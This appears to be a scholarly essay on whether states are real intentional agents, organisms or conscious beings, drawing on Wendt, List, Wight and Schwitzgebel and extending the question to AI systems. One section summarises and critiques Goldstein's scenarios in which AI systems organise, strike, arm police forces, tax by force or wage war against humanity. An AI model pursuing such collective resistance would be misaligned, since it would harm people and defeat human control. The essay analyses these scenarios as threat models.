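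Fixed weights can combine conflicting goals into one set of preferences, but they can't do the same for conflicting beliefs. If Kennedy's advisers in ExCom mostly disagreed about what would happen, then to act as one, the government needed discussion that changed minds or a president who acted on his own estimate. The same difficulty can arise inside each ministry, since a minister rarely controls everyone who works there.

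### Many AI agents

AI systems are easy to copy, which is one reason to ask whether many copies would form one actor. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the huge cost of training a system over millions of instances.

If all the copies have the same complete and transitive ranking of the options, they can't produce a voting cycle, because every vote is unanimous. But the copies may rank the options differently once deployed, because a model's preferences can vary with context and its users give it different instructions. If an AI-run state told one copy to protect the budget, another to win wars and a third to keep allies happy, it could recreate the cycle of the three ministries with a single model. Copies with identical instructions can also conflict. For example, two copies that are each told to finish their own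 task may compete for the same computers.

Copies that want the same outcome may still fail to act together, which Hammond and colleagues call "miscoordination". Bendor and Hammond make the same point about bureaucracies. If each member of a team sees a different part of the situation, and none sees it clearly, even perfectly rational members have to work out who should tell what to whom. Copies that have seen different evidence could also fall into the discursive dilemma, as three ministers can.

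Conversely, a group of different AI agents could do what none of its members would or could do alone. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that we can't attribute to any individual agent. Emergent goals would be much better evidence that the group is a single actor than emergent capabilities would. For example, the Polaris teams were jointly far more likely to succeed than any one of them, but this followed from arithmetic and did not give the group a will of its own.

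The philosopher Simon Goldstein takes up the question in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* because he wants to know whether AI systems and humanity could fight a war. An obvious objection is that the AI systems would have no government to coordinate them. Goldstein answers that they might form one. They could combine their preferences through online polls, use cryptocurrency to pool money without relying on a human government, and punish noncompliant members with cyberattacks.

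He imagines this happening in stages. AI systems might begin by going on strike at companies that employ AI workers, then jointly fund things that benefit all of them, such as research into AI capabilities. Later they could adopt formal rules for collective decisions and set up police forces to protect themselves from rogue humans and AIs. These forces might grow until they could resist a small state, and the AI systems could then impose taxes backed by force. Alternatively, a very large AI corporation could become powerful enough to rival states.

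Some of these stages are harder than they sound. A poll of AI systems may not produce a coherent group ranking, because Arrow's theorem applies to AI voters as much as to ministers. Joint research also invites free riding, because an AI system would benefit from the results whether or not it contributed. Human states deal with this largely through compulsory taxes, which come last in Goldstein's sequence. Copies of one model might trust each other enough to contribute voluntarily, but that would have to be shown.

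Goldstein's second answer is that AI systems could fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and he suggests that AI systems and humans might face each other like two ethnic groups within one country. Poorly coordinated AI systems could still wage a guerrilla war, perhaps in a state with weak institutions, and found a state of their own if they won. He thinks his analysis of the causes of war applies equally to a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different ones, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents.

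This seems more plausible for starting a war than for ending one. A loose swarm can do a lot of damage without agreeing on anything, but a peace settlement needs someone who can accept its terms for the swarm and make the other members comply.

### Humanity against the AI

The basic model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, is even simpler. It has two players, humanity and one AI system, and each can attack the other or ignore it. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

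The objection is that the model assumes two unified players. Humanity has no common government, and the people who would have to deal with a dangerous AI system belong to competing companies, rival states and hostile blocs. The AI side may be just as divided, with systems from different developers pursuing different goals. Goldstein reasonably defends leaving such divisions out of his work on war on the grounds that we can say very little now about the motives of particular future leaders or interest groups.

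Divisions within humanity could make an attack on AI systems either less or more likely. A collective attack might require the cooperation of governments and companies that earn money from the systems, and they could refuse even if a united humanity would have attacked. But one state or company could also attack an AI system against the wishes of almost everyone else, and the system might retaliate against people who had no part in the decision.

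## Wendt's argument that states are real intentional agents

A cabinet that votes by fixed rules, bargains with stable weights or obeys its president may behave like a single actor. The as-if view claims no more than that. Wendt claims that a state really is an intentional agent, even though it consists of nothing but people. He does not number the steps of his 2004 argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

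1. Treating states as persons explains and predicts world politics well.
2. This success would be a miracle if state persons did not exist.
3. The intentions of states cannot be reduced to the intentions of individuals.
4. They can still depend wholly on individuals, so believing in them is compatible with physicalism.
5. States are therefore real intentional agents.

Wendt's appeal to success is his reason for believing that states are agents. His claim that states can't be reduced to people rules out the reply that talk of states is shorthand for talk of people. His claim that states depend on people removes the worry that an irreducible state would have to be a mysterious entity separate from its citizens.

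On Wendt's account, people have a group intention only if they see themselves as members of a group with a common goal, so acting together does not always make them one agent. War requires cooperation of a sort between enemies, since it ends when one side surrenders, but France and Prussia did not become one agent by fighting each other in 1870. Members of a group may pursue their goal loosely, as in a poetry reading group, or under a central authority that can bind them all, as in states and companies. The European Union is a mixed case, with many institutions but decentralised decisions.

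### The miracle argument

Wendt argues that states are real persons by using the miracle argument, which philosophers of science use to defend belief in things that nobody can observe. Nineteenth-century chemists had never seen an atom, but by assuming that atoms existed, they could explain the proportions in which substances combine. It would have been an extraordinary coincidence if the assumption had worked so well and been false. Wendt argues that it would likewise be an extraordinary coincidence if treating states as persons explained their behavior so well and states were not persons. He adds that if the state person were a fiction, one might expect a more precise concept to have replaced it by now, and none has.

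The argument is only as strong as the theories' track record, which Wendt's article doesn't set out. Atomic theory eventually yielded precise numbers, and in the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin found that several unrelated ways of counting the molecules in a given amount of a substance roughly agreed. International relations has no comparable result. Its rational-actor models have a mixed record, and they could do that well even if state agency were a fiction.

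Even excellent predictions might not show that states are real agents. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for over a thousand years using epicycles, small circles on which the planets supposedly moved, although epicycles do not exist. Long use of a concept is even weaker evidence, since we still say that the sun rises even though we know that the Earth turns.

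These theories may also succeed because they refer to real agents other than the ones they name. A forecaster who treated Prussia in the 1860s as a shrewd and ambitious person would have done well, but perhaps only because Bismarck was one. One way to test this is to check whether the forecasts stay good under very different successors. If they do, as Morgenthau's remarks about continuity suggest, something that outlasts the leaders is responsible. That could be the state, but it could also be geography, which isn't an agent.

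List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more cautious version of the argument. Its first premise is that we can't explain the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as agents. The second is that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain what it does, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on this basis. The justification is provisional because we may later find a better theory.

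This version requires only the lack of an adequate alternative, not spectacular predictions. List points to economists' theory of the firm and political realists' models of states, and remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. He excludes the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing. A state full of disagreement can still qualify as an agent if observers need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

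International relations scholars have seldom tried to do without the idea that states are persons, so it is hard to conclude that they cannot. Whether the concept is indispensable or merely convenient depends on whether one can reduce a state's intentions to those of its members.

### Five objections to reduction

Wendt considers the philosopher Michael Bratman the most sophisticated defender of reduction. Roughly, on Bratman's view, "Russia intends to hold the port" is true if some or all Russians personally intend that Russia hold it, and this is common knowledge among them. That is, each believes that the others share the intention, believes that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on. Without this, a colonel who wants to hold the port but suspects that the neighbouring units are about to leave has little reason to stay. "We intend" is then a set of interlocking cases of "I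 intend", so one could in principle drop the reference to Russia's intention.

Wendt collects five objections to this view from the philosophical literature. One is that the reduction is circular. To restate a claim about Russia as a claim about Russians, one has to say who the Russians are, and citizenship is a status that the Russian state confers. One could list the people by name instead, but many of their thoughts would still be about Russia, such as a general's belief that Russia must hold the coast. The objection shows that individuals' intentions often refer to the state, but not that the state is an agent, since people can also think about things that don't exist, such as Father Christmas.

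Groups can also intend things that none of their members intend. Suppose half of a cabinet wants to send 10,000 troops to an ally, the other half wants to send none, and they settle on 5,000. The government now intends to send a number of troops that no minister wanted. The discursive dilemma can have a similar result. A reductionist can answer that each minister intends to carry out the compromise once they have agreed on it. This is plausible for the ministers, but less so for conscripts who would rather desert and obey only out of fear.

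The third objection is that a state's intentions can survive a complete turnover of its members. The United States promised in 1949 to help defend its European allies, and the promise lasted beyond the careers of everyone who made it. Wendt similarly argues that the American intention to invade Iraq may not have depended much on which Americans held it. A state's intention therefore can't be identical to the intentions of a fixed list of people. A reductionist can still say that the state's intention at any given moment consists of the intentions of whoever is in office.

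States also do things that no individual could do, such as waging war or imposing sanctions. Wendt calls this objection "arguably decisive", but it seems weaker than that. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, without creating a fifth agent. List, who agrees with Wendt that states can be agents, says much the same about workers on strike. Together they bring about something that none could alone, but the agents are still the individual workers.

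The last objection is that nobody can intend what they can't control. A farmer can intend to plant wheat but can only hope for rain. Likewise, a trade minister can't strictly intend that her country enforce an embargo, because enforcement depends on thousands of customs officers. The objection is strongest where authority is diffuse. A president whose army reliably obeys him controls an invasion about as well as people control most of their larger projects. This is awkward for Wendt, who thinks central authority makes states better candidates for agency than looser groups.

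Wendt reports that these problems have led many students of the subject to conclude that reduction is "often impossible in practice". But the reductionist form of the as-if view claims only that one could in principle replace talk of states. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather by tracking every molecule of air, but few people conclude that a storm is more than moving air and water. The objections do make it very unlikely that anyone will find a simple translation, in which each intention of the state corresponds to the same intention in its members' heads.

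### Supervenience and multiple realisability

If state intentions don't reduce to individual ones, a physicalist needs some other account of how the two are related. Wendt borrows one from the philosophy of mind. Supervenience is dependence of a whole on its parts such that the same state of the parts always gives the same state of the whole. On this view, two people in exactly the same brain state must be in the same mental state, and two states whose members have exactly the same intentions must themselves have the same intentions. If m stands for the attitudes of all the members and S(m) for the resulting intention of the state, then

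$$m = m' \;\Rightarrow\; S(m) = S(m')$$

Members' views can change without changing the state's intention. When three ministers vote yes or no on a strike, four of the eight possible patterns of votes produce a majority in favour, so the same decision can come about in four ways. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. It allows a state's intention to depend entirely on its members at any given moment without depending on any particular member.

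Wendt's formulation needs a small correction, which is that the attitudes in m must include the members' acceptance of the rules under which they decide. Two cabinets with identical opinions about a strike could decide differently, because a vote of two to one authorises a strike under majority rule but not under unanimity.

Even with the rules fixed, the state's view on a question may not follow from its members' views on that question. List cites formal results to this effect, and the cabinet from the discursive dilemma shows how it can happen. If that cabinet votes on the two premises as separate motions and accepts what follows, it strikes. Suppose a second cabinet uses the same procedure. Its first minister also accepts both premises, but the other two believe the rival is not arming, so the motion that the rival is arming fails and the cabinet does nothing. In each cabinet, only one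 of the three ministers favours a strike.

Asking each minister whether to strike would therefore not be enough to work out what these cabinets will do, but someone who knew the procedure and the ministers' views on both motions could work it out easily. Supervenience rules out a simple translation of the cabinet's decision into the ministers' views on striking, but it permits a more complicated translation. Whether the complicated translation counts as a reduction is partly a matter of definition, and the dispute between Wendt and a reductionist willing to accept it is narrower here than it first appears.

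Wendt draws on the philosophers Margaret Gilbert and John Searle, who both defend group or collective intentions of this kind. In Gilbert's theory, the members of a group need not share its intention, but they must be jointly committed to it. Each member accepts an obligation to act on it, is accountable to the others, and may not withdraw alone. A minister who argued against a war in cabinet and then defends it in parliament is in roughly this position. The theory fits the subjects of a dictatorship less well, because they may never have committed themselves to anything. Gilbert's groups are typically small and voluntary, and she regards them as plural subjects because individuals still do the acting.

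Searle stresses that people must cooperate in acting on a belief, not just know that they share it. Their willingness to do so depends partly on background capacities that are not themselves intentions, including a sense that other people are suitable partners. He concludes that collective intentions are real and irreducible. However, his notion also covers prizefights and wars, in which the opponents are plainly not one agent. By Wendt's own distinction, then, an irreducible collective intention is not enough to make a group an agent.

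### Emergence and the navigation team

Gilbert and Searle still locate intentions inside individual heads, which is why the philosopher Annette Baier finds Searle's theory only superficially different from Bratman's. A stronger alternative is emergence, the view that groups also help to constitute the intentions of individuals. For example, nobody could intend to veto a Security Council resolution if there were no Security Council. If many political thoughts are like this, individuals and groups depend on each other. Wendt admits that emergence is in tension with physicalism and that whether the two are compatible is unsettled.

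To argue that a group itself can think, and not only that its members' thoughts depend on it, Wendt turns to research on distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread over several people or tools. For instance, a person with a calculator can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Wendt's classic example is Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship. To fix a ship's position near land, sailors take bearings on landmarks and report them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart that cross at the ship's position. The plotter can do this without seeing the land, and the sailors who take the bearings don't need to know where the ship is.

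The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina found something similar in physics experiments involving hundreds of people, where no single person directed the work or understood all of it. She argues that the experiment itself replaces the individual as the knower. Ronald Giere does not go that far, but he agrees that the system's cognition can't be reduced to that of its members. Wendt likewise argues that states know how to wage modern war, though no soldier or official knows all the tasks involved. He concludes that if a mind is nothing but computation, as many cognitive scientists assume, states have group minds.

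The doubtful step is from cognition to agency. A navigation team computes a ship's position, but the captain decides where to go. A stock market also combines what thousands of people know into prices that none of them could have calculated, but we don't usually think the market wants anything. Distributed cognition may give a state something like beliefs that no member holds in full, but it doesn't by itself give the state goals.

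Wendt defended supervenience in his 1999 book. By 2004 he preferred emergence, but his argument does not depend on it, because he thinks supervenience alone is enough to make state persons real.

### Wight's structures without intentions

Colin Wight, another theorist of international relations, took part in the same exchange in 2004. He agrees that states are real and don't reduce to their members, so he also rejects the reductionist form of the as-if view. But he holds that a state is a structure, and that agency belongs to the individuals within it. On this view, an embargo and a customs service are real, but only people have intentions, and what we call the state's intentions reduce to theirs.

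Wendt finds Wight's case for the reality of states compelling but thinks Wight stops too early. Wendt argues that the objections to reducing a state to its members also apply to its intentions, since a policy can outlast everyone who adopted it.

This answer is not enough, because many things that outlast and exceed their members have no aims. The English language, for example, has survived a complete turnover of its speakers many times. No speaker could have created it alone, and none controls its grammar. It passes several of the tests that defeat simple reduction, but it is not an agent. Irreducibility therefore supports Wight's position as much as Wendt's, and Wendt needs a different argument for agency.

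The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance provides one test. Taking this stance means predicting something's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. According to Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact to discover. A volcano isn't an intentional system because physics explains it better. If states pass the test, they are intentional systems by definition, and Wight's distinction between a real agent and a structure that we can predict in this way disappears.

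List thinks that this makes agency depend too much on how an observer finds it useful to see things. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency and sets three conditions for agency itself. An agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the two together. A government that adopts an intelligence estimate, aims to keep a neighbour out of a province and moves its army when the estimate changes seems to meet all three conditions, while the English language meets none. But states will meet the conditions to different degrees, and *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) casts doubt on whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent that Wendt describes.

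Wight could still say that every item in that description is something officials do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test of free will that helps answer this objection. An agent passes only if its beliefs and aims make the difference to its actions. Suppose a cabinet votes for an embargo by nine to three. The embargo would still have gone ahead if any one of the nine had voted the other way, so no single minister's intention made the difference. The cabinet's decision did, because there would have been no embargo if the cabinet had decided otherwise.

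Wight's defenders can correctly reply that the nine ministers made the difference together. It is still disputed whether people who vote under a rule that binds everyone are one decision-maker or several, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle this. The case for one is strongest when governments correct the policy over time. If one government after another closes the gaps that smugglers find in the embargo, the embargo's aim explains a pattern that the motives of any particular set of officials don't.

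Wight later complained that scholars can change what they count as an agent within a single sentence. *Rethinking agency in International Relations* (2019) replies that this variety reflects different practical understandings of agency in the world and need not show a lack of rigour. On this view, a diplomat could treat a foreign state as one agent at the negotiating table and as a set of rival factions when writing home without being confused.

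### From group agents to AI systems

Wendt infers that intentionality does not depend on what a thing is made of, because the rational-actor model applies to machines as well as to people. List extends this idea, suggesting that agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in firms and states. On this view, a state is a sort of artificial intelligence whose hardware consists of people and procedures. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's account of collective agents as the most systematic recent one.

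A state consists of people, so its attitudes plausibly supervene on theirs, and one has to show that this doesn't make them reducible. Designers shape an AI system much as parents influence a child, but they are not parts of it, and List sees no reason to think that its attitudes supervene on theirs. For AI systems, one can therefore skip the long argument about reduction to individual human beings and go straight to the three conditions.

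Acting on one's aims is one of those conditions, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, which counts against language models. Successfully interpreting something as an agent is also weaker evidence of agency for a language model than for a state. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might sound like an agent with beliefs and desires whether or not it is one, whereas states are not trained to imitate people.

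*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It cites critics who say that systems based on language models have only an "agentic facade", because they lack long-term planning of their own and goals independent of their prompts. Dependence on prompts is weak evidence against agency, since a system can pursue a goal that others gave it, as a naval squadron does when ordered to blockade a port. Planning is a better test, because a system that loses track of its goal after a few steps meets the conditions for agency only briefly.

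List is mainly interested in who should answer for harm. He recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. He expects similar gaps in responsibility when autonomous AI systems cause harm even though their makers and operators were careful. He therefore proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability.

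*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability fills the responsibility gap only if we already have independent grounds for holding groups responsible. This second point seems right. If a government accepts liability for an autonomous weapon, that makes the state itself responsible only if a state can bear responsibility.

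AI systems could also be members of a group agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form fully automated corporations, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of the agents inside them. It leaves open how much intelligence a group of copies of one language model would gain by working together.

The theory of groups one accepts affects whether group agency could extend to software. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an evolutionary account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work. An account that relies on evolved human capacities might not extend to software. List and Pettit's conditions could, because they concern what a group's intentional states do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that a group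 can meet these conditions even if its members share no beliefs or desires.

An AI-run state would combine the two cases. Its intentions would supervene on the AI systems that made its main decisions as well as on human attitudes. The question of whether a state's intentions reduce to those of its ministers could then be asked about the AI systems. If many systems shared the decisions under fixed rules, much of the argument about cabinets would still apply. If a single system made them all, its aims might simply be the state's aims, and Wendt would have less to explain. Even then, replacing that system overnight with a new version would be a more sudden change than any election, and whether the same state agent survived would depend on how much of the state's policy the new version continued.

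## Whether states are also organisms or conscious

If Wendt and List are right, a state is an agent because it has aims and beliefs and acts on them. A robot might also meet that standard, but human persons are alive and conscious as well. Wendt asks whether states have either of these properties, though his argument about intentions doesn't depend on the answers. He admits that he hesitated to raise the questions, partly because fascists often compared the state to a living body.

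### Five marks of an organism

Hobbes, Hegel and Durkheim all thought of the state as an organism of some kind. Whether they were right depends on what an organism is, and biologists don't agree on that. Wendt quotes a definition of life from NASA, "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", and points out that it would exclude mules, which are sterile. He reports that most biologists have given up looking for a definition, and he works instead with five features that they broadly accept as typical of organisms: individuality, organisation, homeostasis, autonomy and genetic reproduction.

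Like an organism, a state is an individual in the sense that it has limits in space and time and a history of its own. But the parts of an organism also live and die together, unlike the citizens of a state. When East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, some sixteen million people lost their citizenship and went on living. Wendt grants that people in this position lose part of their identity, but that is very different from dying.

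The test of organisation is how far the parts depend on the whole. A piston taken out of a car can do no work but is still a piston, whereas a leg taken off a rat dies. Citizens are somewhere in between. Nobody can be a customs officer without a state, and a state exists only because people act as its officers and citizens. But a customs officer may also be a mother and a cellist, and she could be both without the state. Because citizens have roles that do not depend on the state, they can outlive it, and states pass the test only in part.

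States do better on homeostasis, the capacity to resist decay. An organism maintains a boundary with its surroundings, and its internal structure directs its parts towards keeping that boundary intact. States separate the domestic from the foreign, and David Campbell, a theorist whom Wendt cites, regards foreign policy as a continuing performance of that boundary. Police and armies keep crime and invasion within limits that the state can survive, often for centuries. The likeness is imperfect because the politicians within a state, unlike the organs of a body, can agree to dissolve the whole, as Czech and Slovak politicians did in 1992.

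Autonomy means that an organism's own identity partly determines how it responds to its environment. The organism acts on information that matters to its survival and ignores the rest. Wendt thinks states clearly do this. Huge amounts of information cross their borders every day, and even news that an outsider would find alarming has no effect until someone presents it as a matter of national security. For example, a government might treat a neighbour's new dam as an engineering matter for years before calling it a threat.

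States most clearly fail the test of genetic reproduction, since they have no genes and no parents. The European form of the state spread around the world as governments adopted similar ministries and constitutions, but Wendt compares this to cloning. His requirement of two parents is too strict, since bacteria need only one. The comparison to cloning is also poor, because a clone inherits its genes from a single original, whereas the founders of a new state can take their courts from one country and their parliament from another.

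Wendt concludes that, strictly speaking, states are not organisms.

### Superorganisms and group selection

Wendt proposes that states are superorganisms, like colonies of ants, termites and some bees and wasps. Colonies differ from organisms in the same two ways that states do. Their members are separate creatures that don't immediately die when the colony breaks up, and Wendt holds that colonies don't reproduce genetically in any straightforward sense. Colonies have the other characteristics of organisms. Wendt also cites the biologists Moritz and Southwick's list of features of bee colonies: they contain many members, usually stay in one place, maintain themselves and are well armed.

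The idea of a superorganism is old, but it fell out of favour in the mid-twentieth century because it seemed to require group selection, which is natural selection among whole groups as well as among individuals. Critics such as George Williams and Richard Dawkins argued that group selection hardly ever works, because an animal that sacrifices itself for its group leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that lets others take the risks. After enough generations, only the selfish neighbours' descendants should remain.

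David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober led a revival of the idea. To see how it can work, suppose p is the share of altruists in a group, each selfish member leaves 1 + 2p offspring, and each altruist leaves 0.2 fewer because it helps others. Of two groups of 100, one starts with 80 altruists and the other with 20.

| | Altruists before | Altruists after | Selfish before | Selfish after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
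| First group | 80 | 192 | 20 | 52 |
| Second group | 20 | 24 | 80 | 112 |
| Both together | 100 | 216 | 100 | 164 |

The altruists' share falls within each group, from 80% to 79% in the first and from 20% to 18% in the second. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%, because the first group grows much faster. If the groups stayed apart, the selfish would keep gaining within each until few altruists were left. Altruism lasts only if competition between groups is strong enough to outweigh competition within them.

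Wendt therefore asks how far states suppress competition among their own members. In insect colonies, many workers are born sterile and can't compete to pass on their genes. States use milder methods, which he says include law enforcement and care for the sick and elderly. His main example is war, in which people "in the prime of their reproductive years" die in great numbers for the national interest. He says that group selection among states seems "indisputable" as an empirical matter.

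That is too confident. Many soldiers are conscripts, whose deaths arguably aren't altruistic, but this hardly hurts Wendt, since a state that drafts people and shoots deserters is certainly suppressing competition among its members. Inheritance is a bigger problem. A thriving honeybee colony sends out swarms, which found new colonies with many of the same genes. A state that wins a war has no such offspring, and the losing population usually survives, as the Germans and the Japanese did after 1945. Modern states are also only a few centuries old, which is a short time for selection to change human genes.

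War did change the institutions of Germany and Japan. If war selects among states, it probably does so mainly by destroying some institutions and leading people to copy others. Such selection might still give states some of the functional organisation of a colony, but the genetic argument about altruism would then do little to support the comparison.

### Neumann's narrative self

A superorganism has no skin, so something else must unify it, and for Wendt that is thought. He borrows Hegel's term *Geistesorganismus*, or "thought organism", and suggests that individuals belong to a state by taking part in a shared "narrative of state". The practices that sustain this narrative mark the state's limits. He adds that if a beehive can be a superorganism because of its collective thought, a state presumably can too.

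This brings him close to his critic Iver Neumann. In *Beware of organicism*, Neumann (2004) also asks what a state's self consists of, but his answer doesn't rely on biology. He draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur and on Erik Ringmar, a theorist of international relations, to argue that the self is a narrative structure. Ringmar holds that this is true even of individuals, who turn scattered experiences into the life of one person by telling a story about them. In his view, the story does not refer to a separate self inside the person. Norway's self would similarly consist of stories about a "we" with a common past and a "them" outside it.

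Neumann called Wendt a "dated Durkheimian", after the French sociologist who for a time ascribed a collective consciousness to society. He also objected that organicism, or thinking of states as organisms, treats states as fully formed before they interact, although they partly become what they are through their dealings with others. Wendt answers that this objection is too hasty, because producing a boundary is one of the main things an organism does, so thinking of states as organisms draws attention to how their boundaries are produced.

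The reply works on the narrow point about boundaries, but if a narrative already marks where the state begins and ends, it is unclear what the biology adds. Berenskoetter (2014), in *Parameters of a national biography*, later argued that a shared life story makes a nation-state one community with limits, because it tells the members where they stand in time and space. This can explain how the state outlasts its members, since each generation learns the story from the last. The narrative view has more trouble explaining why people who don't believe the story still pay their taxes. They pay because the tax office will fine them if they don't, which fits Wendt's account of homeostasis rather well.

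Organicism also worries people politically. Anyone who thinks of citizens as cells in a body may find it easy to accept that the state can discard some of them. But Cheah argues in *The rationality of life* that later readers have caricatured the metaphor, which was crucial to the moral and political philosophy of Kant and Fichte. Wendt cites Cheah to show that organicism began as part of the liberal Enlightenment and need not lead to authoritarian politics. These origins offer little reassurance, however, given what conservatives and fascists later did with the idea, and Wendt leaves the question open.

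In *The State as a Person*, Robert Oprisko and Kristopher Kaliher (2014) retrace Wendt's comparison and find the social category of state personhood accurate and useful. They draw on Searle's work on intentionality and on Jennifer Mitzen's theory of ontological security, which holds that states, like people, need a stable sense of who they are. But they reject biological personhood. They argue that an objective biological state cannot exist within a socially constructed world. They also think the biological comparison holds theory back.

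Their conclusion is easier to accept than this argument for it, because socially constructed things can have objective features. People created the Dutch system of dykes and water boards by agreement, but it keeps out the sea whether or not anyone is thinking about it. A better reason to deny that states are biological persons is that they fail the biological tests, as Wendt himself concedes. The remaining dispute is whether the word "superorganism" helps anyone to understand states. Höne (2014), in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, also prefers to think of states in human rather than biological terms.

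### Why Wendt denies that states are conscious

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the way a toothache feels. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no experiences. Wendt asks whether states are like zombies in having no experiences.

He gives three reasons for taking seriously the possibility that states are conscious. Talking about angry and humiliated states is useful, perhaps because the words refer to something real. Some thinkers hold that every organism is conscious to some degree, and superorganisms are much like organisms. Consciousness also matters morally, so a state that had it might have a stronger claim to be valued for its own sake.

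Wendt nevertheless concludes that states can't be conscious if physicalism is true. The narrative theory doesn't help, because having a story is different from experiencing it. A zombie could have a story without experiencing anything, and a cat presumably feels things even though it tells no story. Physicalists would explain experience by an organism's physical make-up. But a state is at most a superorganism, held together by thought, so Wendt thinks it lacks the physical basis that experience would need.

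Todd Hall describes how speech acts can "angerize" a state by violating the identity in its national narrative. For example, a foreign leader insults the country, and its politicians and newspapers respond as if the insult were personal. Individuals feel the anger, and their feelings are spread across millions of separate minds, whereas one person's experience is generally unified. Wendt calls this an "ersatz subjectivity", in which individuals feel the state's emotions on its behalf.

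The step from physicalism to his conclusion is weak. A state's boundary may depend on thought, but the state still consists of physical things, including human bodies, telephone cables and filing cabinets. To show that these cannot support experience, a physicalist would have to say which physical arrangements can, and Wendt himself stresses that nobody can yet explain consciousness even in individuals.

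### Schwitzgebel and Lerner on conscious states

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argued in a 2015 article that if materialism, or physicalism, is true, the United States is probably conscious. He uses "the United States" to mean a large physical thing whose parts include its people.

He starts with imaginary aliens. One species resembles squid and can detach its limbs, which contain parts of its brain and stay in contact with the rest by light signals. Another looks like woolly mammoths and behaves much like humans, but has millions of tiny insects inside instead of neurons. If we met these creatures, talked to them and admired their art, it would seem prejudiced to deny they were conscious merely because their brains were scattered or made of insects. So a materialist shouldn't insist that a conscious being have neurons,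 or that its parts touch.

Materialists usually also attribute a brain's consciousness to its complex exchanges of information, its flexible responses to the environment and some ability to monitor itself. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has these in abundance. It counts its own population, watches its rivals and reacts to threats, and he thinks it does so about as intelligently as a small mammal. Most materialists believe that rabbits are conscious, so he sees no principled reason for them to exclude the United States. He doesn't claim outright that it is conscious, and a reader who finds the conclusion absurd could take it as a reason to doubt materialism.

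Adam Lerner brought this kind of argument into international relations in 2021. According to *Awkward States* (2022), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he argued that if minds are systems of representation and emotion that different materials can realise, then states may be able to realise them. Lerner also appealed to properties of groups that can't be restated as properties of individuals, and to emotions that arise only in communal experience. He used the model to suggest that a state itself could feel insecure about its identity, beyond the insecurity of its citizens.

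*Awkward States* praises Lerner's case but finds gaps in it. It argues that facts about language don't settle what exists. Norwegians can be numerous although no single Norwegian can, and nobody infers from this that Norwegians have a collective mind. Similarly, communal emotions don't show that the community itself has emotions. A school dance can be awkward in a way that no pupil could be alone in a bedroom, but the pupils are still the ones who feel it. The post also objects that Lerner identifies introspection and self-awareness with certain functions of states. A government may have an audit office, but calling its audits introspection assumes that states can have minds.

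Schwitzgebel's argument is harder to answer. One reply is that a conscious being can't be part of a larger conscious being. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi defends a rule of this kind, that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. A human brain is far more integrated than a country, so only the people would be conscious. But the rule has the odd consequence that if a country's communications improved until it was more integrated than its citizens' brains, the citizens' experiences would vanish, though they might go on talking and behaving exactly as before.

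A simpler reply is that a country's behavior gives us no reason to think it has a mind of its own. The insects inside the mammoth-like alien can't write poems, so a poem by the alien about its grief is a reason to credit the whole animal with a mind. The people inside the United States can write poems, and they also write its diplomatic notes. Their minds and procedures already account for everything the country does. This doesn't prove that the country feels nothing, since neurons may likewise account for everything a person does, and people are still conscious. But we each know about human consciousness from our own experience, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a country.

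### Wendt's quantum alternative

Wendt questioned physicalism instead. In 2004 he already thought panpsychism, the view that consciousness in some sense exists at every level of nature, was a more promising basis for the idea that states are conscious. In *Quantum Mind and Social Science* (2015) he combined it with the hypothesis that consciousness is a quantum phenomenon, and described human beings as "walking wave functions". A wave function is the mathematical description physicists use to calculate how likely each possible observation is.

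If he is right, his earlier objection is much weaker. Matter would already have a mental side, so a state would not need special non-physical material to have experiences. He also argued that language can entangle people's minds in the quantum sense, so that they are less separate than their bodies make them appear. According to Duck of Minerva, his quantum social science depends heavily on a theory of corporate consciousness, but the few other scholars in the field who use quantum ideas have mostly not taken up that theory.

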